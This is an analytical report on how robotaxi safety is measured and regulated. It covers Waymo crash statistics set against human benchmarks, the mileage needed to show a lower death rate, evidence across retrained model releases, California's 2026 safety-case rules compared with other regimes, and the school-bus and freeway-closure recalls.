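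Neither study adjusts for time of day, because human mileage figures are annual totals. Crash rates are generally higher late at night. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, which may mean that Waymo does more of its driving at night. If so, Waymo looks worse than it would with the adjustment.

### Crashes and fault

Waymo's comparison includes crashes that were someone else's fault. This makes sense because human crash rates include them too, and because legal fault can hide a driving problem. If a Waymo car brakes hard for a shadow and the car behind hits it, the following driver may be legally at fault, but the Waymo car still helped cause the crash.

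Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes and possibly in another five. It hit other vehicles from behind at a rate 91% lower than human drivers did. It was hit from behind at a rate 40% lower, but the interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so there may be no difference. On Waymo's hub, 88 of the 183 injury crashes are front-to-rear. That is 48% fewer than the human benchmark, compared with 96% fewer for crashes between vehicles at intersections. It would be useful to know how many of the front-to-rear crashes followed unnecessary braking.

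Judgements about who hit whom also depend on the companies' own accounts. Jang checked the language model's reading against the contact points recorded in the SGO forms. In 26 crashes, the contact points indicated that the automated car had struck the other party, but the language model's reading matched them in only seven. IIHS used human readers, who may be more careful, but they also relied on the companies' accounts.

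Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police records don't list untouched vehicles. For example, if a Waymo car stops in a lane and two other cars collide while swerving around it, the comparison omits that crash.

### Tesla, Zoox and other companies

No federal rule requires companies to publish their driverless mileage. Waymo does so voluntarily, but other companies publish little or none, so researchers usually can't calculate their crash rates.

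Of the 159 crashes that IIHS judged to be at least possibly police-reportable, Waymo had 89, Cruise 50, Zoox 10 and all other companies together 10. Zoox's crash rate would be more than twice the human rate of 4.06 per million miles if it had driven one million miles, but about a quarter of the human rate if it had driven ten million.

Safety monitors make comparison even harder. If a company's software would crash ten times per million miles by itself, and a person in the car prevents nine of those crashes, the company would report one crash per million miles, a rate that reflects both the software and the person. In the IIHS data, all the crashes of cars with no human on board involved Waymo or Cruise cars, so Zoox's ten crashes are little evidence of how its cars would perform alone.

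The IIHS data end in December 2024, so they don't cover Tesla's robotaxi service, which opened in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars. The SGO covers Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" as a level 2 system. From July 2021 to November 2023, companies reported more than 2,400 crashes of cars with driver assistance and nearly 340 of automated vehicles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). These totals don't show which technology is safer, because far more cars have driver assistance and their drivers are supposed to be watching the road.

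Cruise had 41 crashes in driverless operation that may have been police-reportable, 38 of them in 2023, and it stopped driverless operation that October. IIHS could describe these crashes, but without mileage data it couldn't tell whether Cruise's cars crashed more often than human drivers.

Jang compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require the missing mileage. Among crashes with an injury, an airbag deployment or a tow, automated cars rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Without Waymo the figure is 14 per 100, but the interval runs from 0 to 45 because there are so few crashes. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share of the total for automated cars than for human drivers. The mix doesn't measure the crash rate, so a company could have this favourable mix and still crash too often.

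Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require monthly mileage reports by location, with supervised and driverless miles listed separately. They also found their own method unsustainable, because three people can't keep reading every crash report as fleets grow.

### Criticisms of the Waymo comparison

**The average driver is a low standard.** Teoh and colleagues note that human crash rates include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a robotaxi can beat those rates without being safe. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average driver shows their effect on today's roads, and that there is no reliable mileage data for sober, attentive drivers alone. The Swiss Re comparison with newer cars only partly answers the objection. Those cars have better safety features, but some of their drivers are drunk or distracted too. The average driver is the right benchmark for deciding whether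 robotaxis reduce injuries. A claim of "absence of unreasonable risk" needs more evidence, and Waymo agrees that its safety case, not its crash comparison, has to support that claim.

**A crash is less likely to injure someone when the automated car is empty.** In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 cars had no one in them. Of the crashes with empty cars, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with occupied cars. Jang calculated that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that cause an injury. This figure doesn't cover crashes per mile.

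Waymo replies that its injury count includes people outside its cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. This is a good reply, because crashes that deployed an airbag fell by 82%, the same as crashes that caused an injury. The exact injury reduction for a car with passengers is unknown, since Waymo doesn't publish how many miles its cars drove empty.

**Waymo's driving record covers a limited set of roads and includes few catastrophic crashes.** Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo's benchmark covers the same areas, so the comparison is fair but limited to those places. Teoh and colleagues likewise warn that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations. The risk of catastrophic crashes is harder to assess, because even hundreds of millions of miles include very few.

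### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

The arithmetic for the 3,000 night crossings also applies to miles, if fatal crashes happen at a constant rate. After *N* miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*N* per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

At a human rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, a developer needs about 240 million miles without a death to show that its vehicles have a lower rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* puts the US rate at 1.34 in 2022 and between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. Across that range, the developer would need 214 to 273 million miles.

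The IIHS study provides a closer benchmark for Waymo. On non-freeway roads in Waymo's areas, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the national one partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, as Waymo does for its own vehicles. With this benchmark, about 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough.

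These are minimum distances. A car with half the human rate would still have a 78% chance of being in at least one fatal crash within 136 million miles, and would then need to drive further to prove it was better.

IIHS found no fatal Waymo crash up to the end of 2024, but this is weak evidence about deaths because the cars had driven only 50 million miles. By the rule of three, the upper limit is 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

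Waymo has since passed 271 million miles, but its hub combines deaths with serious injuries, and the company says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. The table gives the 95% upper limit for different numbers of fatal crashes, whoever caused them:

| Fatal crashes | Upper limit per 100 million miles, after 271.3 million miles | Upper limit per 100 million miles, after 24 million miles |
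|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 19.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 26.2 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 32.3 |

Over the whole record, Waymo could have one fatal crash and still show a rate below the human 2.2, but not two.

### One record, many releases

The 24-million-mile column matters because no single release drove the whole record. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so a release replaced after six weeks would have driven about 24 million. Even with no fatal crashes, that record could at best establish a fatal crash rate below 12.5 per 100 million miles, a limit almost six times the human rate in Waymo's areas.

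For less severe crashes, one release can show much more. The table applies Waymo's published rates, and the IIHS human rate for fatal crashes, to 24 million miles:

| Outcome | Human drivers | Waymo, at its pooled rate | Could one release show a lower rate than humans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 90 | 16 | Yes |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 39 | 7 | Yes |
| Serious injury or death | 5 | 0.3 | Yes, with no more than one crash |
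| Fatal crash | 0.5 | Unknown | No |

Six weeks of data are enough to show that a release has fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but often not enough to show that it is worse than the previous release. Suppose a new student has 50% more injury crashes, so that 24 are expected instead of 16. A test with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm would require at least 24 crashes, so it would detect the decline only about half the time.

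The pooled record is even less sensitive to a worse release. If a release had twice the usual rate of injury crashes for 24 million miles, Waymo's overall reduction in those crashes would fall only from 82% to 81%.

Pooled miles therefore come from a series of student models. Waymo defends pooling by noting that researchers also pool data when they study automatic emergency braking across several carmakers, and that splitting the data makes each result less certain. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the effect of the service as a whole, but it doesn't show that the next Driver works, just as a study showing that emergency braking works on average doesn't show that next year's version works. Waymo accepts this distinction and uses crash data after a release to check whether its safety framework works.

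On that view, the record is mainly evidence about Waymo's process for approving releases, and the rule of three applies to releases as well as miles. If Waymo had approved a hypothetical 30 releases and none had turned out to be bad, up to about 10% of releases from the same process could still be bad. This limit also assumes that Waymo would have noticed a bad release, and it could hardly detect a higher rate of deaths, though it could detect a higher rate of injury crashes.

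Outsiders can do a rough check for continuity by subtracting Waymo's December 2025 figures from those for June 2026. In the four cities that both sets cover, the results are:

| Outcome | Up to December 2025 (170.7 million miles) | January to June 2026 (about 92 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 122 crashes, 0.71 per million miles | 54 crashes, 0.59 per million miles |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 48 crashes, 0.28 per million miles | 30 crashes, 0.33 per million miles |
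| Serious injury or death | 3 crashes, 0.02 per million miles | 0 crashes |

The injury rate fell and the airbag rate rose, but chance could explain both changes. The absence of new serious-injury crashes is encouraging, though some police reports may still have been missing. Waymo may also have revised older cases between the two dates. The newer releases show no clear decline in safety, which supports pooling them with the older ones. But the half-year covers several months of software updates, so its totals could hide one bad release.

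### When old miles count for a new student

Whether old miles are good evidence for a new student depends on what has changed:

| Change since the last release | How far the old record applies |
|---|---|
| A software fix that leaves the student's weights unchanged | Mostly, except for driving that the fix affects |
| The same teacher, with the student retrained on more data | Where tests show that the two students behave alike |
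| A new teacher or a new method of distillation | Weakly, until the new student has its own test results and road record |
| New sensors | Weakly, because the student receives different inputs |
| A new kind of road or weather | Not to the new conditions |

The developer can justify continuity after retraining by comparing the old and new students in each scenario class, as it would compare a teacher with its student. Early road data can't replace this comparison, because a student could lose the ability to recognise a person lying in the road without the loss showing up in data from its first 24 million miles.

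For deaths, continuity also requires assuming that a low rate of injury crashes means a low rate of fatal ones. This assumption is plausible if the new student crashes in the same ways as the old one, only less often, but it fails if the new student has a rare fault that appears mainly in severe situations, such as failing to detect a stopped lorry when driving at high speed.

Insurers face a similar problem when they have a long record for an old risk and a short one for a new risk. They use credibility weighting, which *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies to self-driving cars whose ODD changes. A simple version for releases would be:

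Estimated rate = *Z* × new release's rate + (1 − *Z*) × older releases' rate, where *Z* = *m*/(*m* + *k*)

Here *m* is the number of miles the new release has driven, and *k* is the number of miles the old record counts as when used as evidence about the new release. Suppose a new release has 24 injury crashes in 24 million miles, a rate of 1.0 per million, while the older releases had a rate of 0.67. If every old mile counts fully, *k* is 271 million and the estimate is 0.70. If the developer has changed the teacher and counts the old record as only 24 million miles, the estimate is 0.84. The developer must still use judgement to choose *k*, but a reviewer can see how much the claim depends on continuity between releases and ask for the tests that justify it.

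## What companies must file with regulators

An outside reviewer can require such tests only with legal authority. In California, that authority belongs mainly to the DMV, which adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls them the most comprehensive in the country. Robotaxi companies also answer to the California Public Utilities Commission, whose separate requirements did not change, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

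### What California asks for

Every application for a permit to test or deploy autonomous vehicles must now include a "comprehensive description" of the safety case. Under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the safety case must show that the automated driving system "does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury", which is close to the top-level claim in Waymo's safety case.

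The company has to describe its evidence in five areas: functional safety (faults in hardware and software), safety of the intended function (a system that has no faults but still isn't good enough), AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. It also has to cover 14 "core safety information elements", or explain why any of them doesn't apply. Some elements, marked with an asterisk in the list, apply only to driverless testing and deployment.

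| Element | What the description covers |
|---|---|
| Use case | How the company will use the ADS, the expected fleet size and likely hazards |
| ODD* | The conditions in which the car will drive |
| System design | How the main parts interact, leaving out proprietary details |
| Vehicle integration | Changes to the base vehicle and their effect on its safety features |
| Validation and verification | How the company tests the system and deals with failed tests |
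| Human–machine interaction | How the car communicates with people |
| Safety management | How the company finds and handles risks, with examples of past incidents |
| Fleet operation | Damage, inspections and maintenance |
| Remote operations* | When remote staff help, what they see and how long the signal takes |
| Incident response | Plans, rehearsals and investigations of causes |
| After a crash | Help for the people involved and collection of data |
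| First responders* | How police and fire crews deal with the car |
| Cybersecurity | Goals and methods |
| Misuse* | Guidance for passengers and the car's response to misuse |

None of the 14 elements mentions how the company trained its driving model. A teacher model would fit best under AI safety, which the rules require but don't define. In its statement of reasons, the California DMV says only that AI safety concerns risks unique to machine learning, and it cites no particular standard. A company could describe its teacher model, its student model and the tests comparing them, or it could address AI safety without mentioning the teacher.

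The DMV asks companies to explain how their evidence supports the safety case. It chose not to collect all the evidence because that "may be highly technical and voluminous". Companies must also identify the standards and methods they used. The DMV doesn't prescribe a standard because it recognises that no single one covers automated driving.

This is reasonable for a state agency, but some errors are visible only in the underlying evidence. In the earlier night-driving example, the developer could truthfully report 3,000 crossings without a failure, and a reviewer who saw only that summary wouldn't learn who or what chose the scenes without thinking to ask.

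### The minimum mileage

A company first tests with a driver in the car, then without one, and only then can it apply to deploy a driverless service. The minimum distances come from the testing rules and California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*:

| Before the company can apply for | Light vehicles | Heavy-duty vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless testing | 50,000 miles with a test driver | 500,000 miles with a test driver |
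| Driverless deployment | 50,000 miles without a driver | 500,000 miles without a driver |
| A major change to either driverless permit | 25,000 miles | 250,000 miles |

Low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles at each stage. Truck developers need 500,000 miles at each stage, but they can drive up to 400,000 of those in other states if the conditions are comparable and they give California the same data.

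These distances are too short to measure crash risk. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash would still leave a 95% upper limit of 60 crashes per million miles, about 15 times the rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles that IIHS found for human drivers. The rules also don't require the miles to be crash-free or to come from one software version. The mileage requirement ensures that the company has some experience of the roads in its ODD, but the DMV has to judge the risk from the rest of the application.

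That application includes operational data, such as crash reports and records of hard braking. California DMV counts a braking event only if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, and is on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The overcautious release in the earlier cut-in example braked at 4 metres per second squared, so its stops would not be counted. Companies must also report what type of object the ADS recognised as the reason for braking, so if the car mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, the report could list a pedestrian.

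### Who reviews the case

The company judges its safety case before the regulator does. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* requires it to certify that it has tested the vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe to deploy. A company representative signs each plan or report under penalty of perjury.

The DMV then approves the application if it is complete and the company's testing satisfies the department that the ADS doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. The DMV can ask for more information and consult outside experts, but the rules don't require it to, even for a company's first driverless service.

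An outside machine learning specialist could help the DMV by asking companies how often the student model agrees with its teacher in each class of scenario, or what share of the teacher's mistakes the student repeats. The DMV might receive this evidence without outside help, but the filing rules don't specifically require it.

### Does a retrained student need a new permit?

After approval, a company has to apply for an amended deployment permit before it makes any of seven changes:

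1. Operating at a different SAE level of automation.
2. Driving on a different type of road.
3. Raising the maximum speed by more than 15 mph.
4. Driving in a different geographic area.
5. Removing a restricted condition, such as a ban on driving in heavy fog.
6. Adding a different make or model of vehicle.
7. Changing the days or hours of operation.

The application must include an updated description of the safety case. The rules for driverless testing have a nearly identical list.

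Neither list includes retraining the student, replacing the teacher or changing the distillation method, and the rules do not mention these changes elsewhere. A company could put a new student in every car without amending its permit, as long as the cars kept to the same roads, areas, hours and other approved limits. If the new student could drive in fog, the company would need an amendment only to lift its fog restriction.

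The list of changes that require an amendment is a poor guide to how much each change affects risk. A company must file an amendment to run the same software an hour later in the evening, but the speed rule alone does not require one for raising the top speed from 50 to 65 mph on the same type of road, even though this increases braking distance by 69%.

Two other clauses don't clearly cover retraining. One lets the DMV suspend a permit immediately if a company deploys "autonomous vehicle functions that were not disclosed" in its application, but a student that does the same job with different weights probably doesn't count as a new function. The other lets the DMV act if a company fails to report certain changes to its application within ten business days, but it refers back to the section containing the seven changes and doesn't clearly add an eighth.

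The history of the rules supports this narrow reading. An earlier draft would have required companies to refile the safety case within ten business days of any material change to its core elements. The California DMV dropped this requirement after commenters objected that "material" was unclear and that reporting every change would be burdensome.

The rules provide for frequent updates. Companies must certify that they will update the ADS when safety requires it. If a customer owns or leases the car, the company can't let its ADS drive on public roads until the car has the available updates that the company has "fully validated and released". The company, rather than the DMV, validates these updates.

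A testing permit lasts two years, and the company must describe its safety case again to renew it. A deployment permit doesn't expire, so its holder never has to file a new description for renewal. The deployment rules also set no deadline for existing permit holders to file their first description, and a company could wait until it wanted to make one of the seven changes that require one.

### Restricting a permit

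The DMV has more influence over a new student model after something goes wrong. It can cut the number of cars in an area, shrink the operational design domain, shorten the hours or require a person in the car. It normally gives 30 days' notice before it suspends a deployment permit, but it can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before it could finish investigating. It can also immediately suspend vehicles with an open federal recall of their automated driving system, and act against a company that misrepresented safety information.

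To get a restriction lifted, the company has to show how it fixed the problem. If the fix is a retrained student model, the DMV would have a reason to examine the retraining. During an investigation, the DMV can also ask for the software version, which identifies the release but not what changed in training.

### Other regulators

The table compares California's rules with five other sets. Two of the five were still drafts in early 2026, and Britain's scheme was not yet fully in force.

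| Rules | Who judges the case | When | What is public | Training and updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, adopted April 2026 | The DMV, with outside experts if it wants them | Before testing and deployment, with powers to restrict later | Applications, apart from protected business information | AI safety evidence in the application, but no new filing for retraining alone |
| US federal law | The company, then NHTSA if it suspects a defect | Mostly after deployment | Voluntary self-assessments, crash reports, recalls and exemption requests | Only if NHTSA asks during an investigation |
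| UN regulation on automated driving, draft of January 2026 | A national approval authority, in countries that use type approval | Before sale, with monitoring afterwards | Little beyond the approval | Audits can reach development, and changes that affect the approval go back to the authority |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, in force since 2022 | A national approval authority | Before sale, with reports afterwards | Little beyond the approval | Much the same as under the UN draft |
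| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The Department for Transport | Before use, with monitoring afterwards | A register of authorisations and government reports on performance | Depends on detailed rules under the Act |
| China's mandatory standard, draft of early 2026 | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Before sale | The standard, but not the company's evidence | The ministry approves remote updates that involve automated driving |

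In the United States, no federal agency approves an automated driving system before it goes on the road. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes and airbags. Since 2017, NHTSA has invited developers to publish voluntary safety self-assessments on 12 topics, but it doesn't approve the assessments. Its main power is to investigate defects, including those in software, and order recalls.

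NHTSA reviews some vehicles in advance, when a company requests an exemption from a safety standard. A developer might need one to sell a car without a steering wheel. The review concerns the departure from the standard, so a robotaxi with ordinary controls can avoid it.

Filing requirements could change under a planned NHTSA rule on ADS performance assessment (RIN 2127-AM99) or under bills in Congress. Some of these bills, such as the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require a safety case. Neither the rule nor the bills are in force. The effect of a safety case requirement would depend largely on whether NHTSA had to review the safety case before deployment or could only request it later.

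In the EU, a national authority must approve a vehicle before it goes on the market. The authority examines the manufacturer's safety documents, audits how it manages safety and has the vehicle tested. A draft UN regulation sets out a similar process and explicitly requires a safety case. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it on for a vote that June. A parallel version is for countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

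Under type approval, the manufacturer assesses whether a software update affects the approval and, if it does, must go back to the authority. This could cover a retrained student model that changes how the car drives, even in the same city and at the same speed, so the trigger is broader than California's. But it still depends on the manufacturer's judgement about which changes matter.

Britain's Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, and the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. The Act calls for safety principles that make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a stricter standard than the average driver in Waymo's crash comparison. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information in some circumstances, which gives companies a strong reason to disclose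 known weaknesses in a student model.

**China.** The draft standard covers level 3 and level 4 systems. The older, separate rule on updates, as written, would also cover a retrained student model that a company sends to its cars over the air. This makes China's rules the closest of the six to a review of each release, though outsiders can't check how closely the ministry examines the training.

### Reading a public filing

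The voluntary self-assessments are the easiest filings to read. Waymo published its first in October 2017. It lists 28 driving skills that the US Department of Transportation had recommended for testing, plus 19 that Waymo added, and explains in detail how Waymo tested one manoeuvre.

In the example, a car turns left on a flashing yellow arrow in Mesa, Arizona, and must yield to oncoming traffic. Waymo rebuilt the intersection in simulation and had the virtual car repeat the turn. It then varied details such as the speed of oncoming cars and the timing of the lights.

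The filing shows that Waymo had identified this left turn as a hazard and had a sensible way to practise it. It does not give the number of variations the car failed, the score it needed to pass or the results for a particular release. A safety case needs all three to support the claim that the car turns left safely. The description also dates from years before Waymo announced its foundation model, so it provides almost no evidence about a current student model.

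California's new filings should contain more, because companies must describe their evidence and give examples of incidents. The public may not see all of it. In 2022, Waymo sued the DMV to keep parts of its driverless permit application out of a public records release, arguing that they were trade secrets. Those parts included how its cars handle certain conditions and how the company responds to collisions. The court let Waymo keep some of the details secret (Hawkins, *Waymo wins bid to keep some of its robotaxi safety details secret*).

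The DMV's form shows which questions a company had to answer in its application. Under the 2026 rules, these include how the car behaves outside its operational design domain (ODD) and how it comes to a controlled stop after a failure. Where the answers are blacked out, readers know only that the DMV received them and found them good enough.

### What the industry objected to

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), the carmakers' trade group, objected early that safety cases contain confidential business information and that the draft did not fully define what they should include. The California DMV responded to the second objection by adding the 14 elements. On confidentiality, it points to the state's trade secret protections and notes that outside experts must sign confidentiality agreements.

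These protections address the fear that a competitor could read the filing. They do less for the public, because outsiders would need the evidence that companies most want to protect, such as how they train their models, to check a claim about distillation. Review by independent experts under a confidentiality agreement is a good compromise if the DMV uses it.

Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, objected in its comments on the revised draft that the DMV had not published criteria for selecting and qualifying experts. The DMV replied that state law encourages it to consult specialists and that reviewing applications takes the same expertise as writing the rules. This justifies using experts, but the adopted rules still contain no criteria for choosing them, and an expert on brakes might know little about teacher models.

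Companies also objected to the amount of reporting and the short deadlines. The DMV gave way on several points. For example, it dropped fixed deadlines for answering its inquiries and delayed some of the new reports by 120 days.

The DMV's most important concession for distilled models was to drop the duty to refile after material changes. Critics fairly complained that "material" was vague, but the DMV could have listed the changes that count, such as a new teacher model or a new distillation method. Instead, it plans to request an updated description through a Request for Information when it needs one. The adopted rules describe these requests as a way to investigate incidents, so the DMV may not learn that a company has replaced its teacher model until after an incident.

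## Failures after release: recalls and restrictions

In two cases, faults in Waymo's cars got past the approval process, and more incidents followed after Waymo issued a fix. In the first, cars drove past stopped school buses. In the second, they drove into closed freeway lanes.

The best evidence comes from recall reports, which a company must file with NHTSA when it finds a safety defect. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually a software update. Waymo left the report form's field for the cause blank in both the school bus report and its June 2026 freeway report, though it gave partial explanations elsewhere in each. No public document traces any of these failures to distillation.

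### Passing school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature began causing problems after the 20 August 2025 software release, which changed how the automated driving system predicted what other road users would do. A car would stop for a school bus, the software would wrongly classify the car as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on with the stop arm still out.

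Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. Its field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. A media report documented an incident in Atlanta on the same date, in which a Waymo car drove around the front of a bus near children who were getting off. That report led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) noted that Waymo was driving about two million miles a week and judged that earlier incidents of this kind were likely.

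On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee, which reviews problems on the road, decided to send out a fix before the next regular release. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November. The Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, and Waymo filed the report on 10 December. The report covered 3,067 vehicles and listed 12 citations but no collisions.

The priority-vehicle feature behind the fault predated the August release, but the safety case for that release still had to show that cars would stay stopped for school buses. Tests of the new prediction method alone could have missed the fault, as could older tests of the priority-vehicle feature. The test most likely to catch it would have run the old and new releases on the same school bus scenes and counted how often the car moved before the stop arm retracted. The recall report doesn't mention such a test, so Waymo may have run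 one with too few scenes or not run one.

The committee made its decision 38 days after the first known event, and the fix reached every car 18 days later. The report lists no restriction on driving near schools in the meantime.

### Why more cars passed buses after the fix

On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix, one of its cars approached a stopped school bus in Austin. The car stopped correctly, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

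The Austin failure began when a remote agent gave the waiting car wrong information, whereas in the recall report the software misjudged whether the car was blocking the bus. Even a perfect fix to the priority-vehicle feature might not have prevented the Austin failure. Waymo's safety case covers remote assistance as well as the software, so it needed evidence on how often agents answer the car's question wrongly, and on whether the car should drive on when its own cameras show an extended stop arm.

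Education Week (2026) reported that the Austin school district had documented 23 illegal passes of its school buses by Waymo vehicles by January, and that the violations continued after the recall. The Austin and Atlanta districts asked Waymo not to offer rides during school pickup and drop-off hours. Cameras on the Austin buses recorded the violations. This footage is unusually good evidence because the cameras don't depend on Waymo's models, so they can catch a violation even if the Driver and the Critic both miss it.

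NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles on 6 November 2026 to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix. The article gives 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. The Austin figure probably comes from an older count, since Education Week had reported 23 there ten months earlier.

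NHTSA says most of the Waymo school bus incidents it counted came after the software fix, but the fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the period after it was much longer. The fault was widespread for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the fix, and the query opened about 50 weeks afterwards. If there were ten incidents in the first period and 11 in the second, most would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by 80%. The true figures could also show little improvement. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA marked the total as confidential, so outsiders can't tell.

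Waymo says it has had no citations since March. That is encouraging, but violations can go unrecorded or uncited, and there are fewer chances for them when schools close for the summer.

In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the right evidence in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It requested the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would give an incident rate per encounter. It also requested the software version in each incident, the role of remote assistance, and every related test and simulation with its pass criteria. The request defines the system to include data and related systems "on or off the vehicle", which is arguably broad enough to cover a teacher model. Waymo could have included most of this evidence in its safety case before the August release, but NHTSA had to request it after robotaxis had driven past children getting off school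 buses.

### Driving into closed freeway lanes

The freeway case had more rounds of failure and response. The table combines Waymo's filings with later news reports:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six times, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them |
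| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day, then filed a recall and updated the software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars entered closed lanes eight times | No public restriction |
| 9 November | Three cars entered closed lanes | California restricted Waymo's freeway driving from 11 November, after a further incident with the highway patrol |

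The April measures dealt mainly with closures that Waymo could know about in advance. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed on 17 June, doesn't specify where the first restrictions applied or when they ended. By 18 May, though, Waymo cars were on Bay Area freeways, where they drove into closed lanes.

In that filing, Waymo explains that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The two explanations call for different tests. A simple rule against entering coned-off lanes might have stopped a car that recognised the closure but gave more weight to another hazard, but the rule would not have been triggered in a car that failed to recognise the closure.

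The remedy addressed both. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), as amended on 2 July, the new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and expanded remote assistance. It began updating cars on 16 June and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. Every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

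Before it resumed, Waymo needed evidence that the updated cars would stay out of closures besides the ones that had exposed the fault. It could have staged closures on a test track with different cone spacings, missing signs and traffic pushing the car towards the cones. It could also have driven past real closures with a safety driver. Cars that entered 1% of closures would still have about a 60% chance of avoiding 50 in a row. The filing doesn't give the number of closures tested or a pass mark.

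Cars still entered closed lanes in October and November despite these measures, and the public record doesn't explain why. The new software might have failed to recognise some layouts, or recognised them but prioritised something else. More freeway driving might also have exposed the cars to more closures. Without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly, outsiders can't tell whether the June update reduced the rate at which cars entered closed lanes.

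### California's restriction and Waymo's pause

In KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026), California DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman says the freeway restriction followed "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. These included three cars entering a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. He says these incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May entries.

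Groveman also cited a Waymo car that appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which a highway patrol car slows all the traffic behind it. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its path.

The restriction covers testing and driverless service on California freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide, and on 19 November it filed two recalls, one of which concerns the closed lanes. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of November.

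The other recall concerns police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo completed that update on 6 November, before filing the recall. A safety case for this behaviour has to show that the car can retain an instruction when it can't see the person who gave it. A test built from single images would miss the problem, which depends on what the car saw a few seconds earlier.

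In June, Waymo decided for itself when the fix was good enough to resume. Now the California DMV will lift the freeway restriction only when Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action.

### How many vehicles each action covered

Vehicle counts differ because the actions covered different groups of cars on different dates:

| Action | Vehicles | Generation of Waymo's ADS |
|---|---|---|
| School bus investigation, October 2025 | About 2,000 (estimate) | Fifth |
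| School bus recall, December 2025 | 3,067 | Fifth |
| Flooded-road recall, May 2026 | 3,791 | Fifth and sixth |
| Freeway construction recall, June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth, if capable of driverless freeway driving |
| School bus query, November 2026 | 2,895 | Not stated in the reports |
| Closed-lane recall, November 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth |

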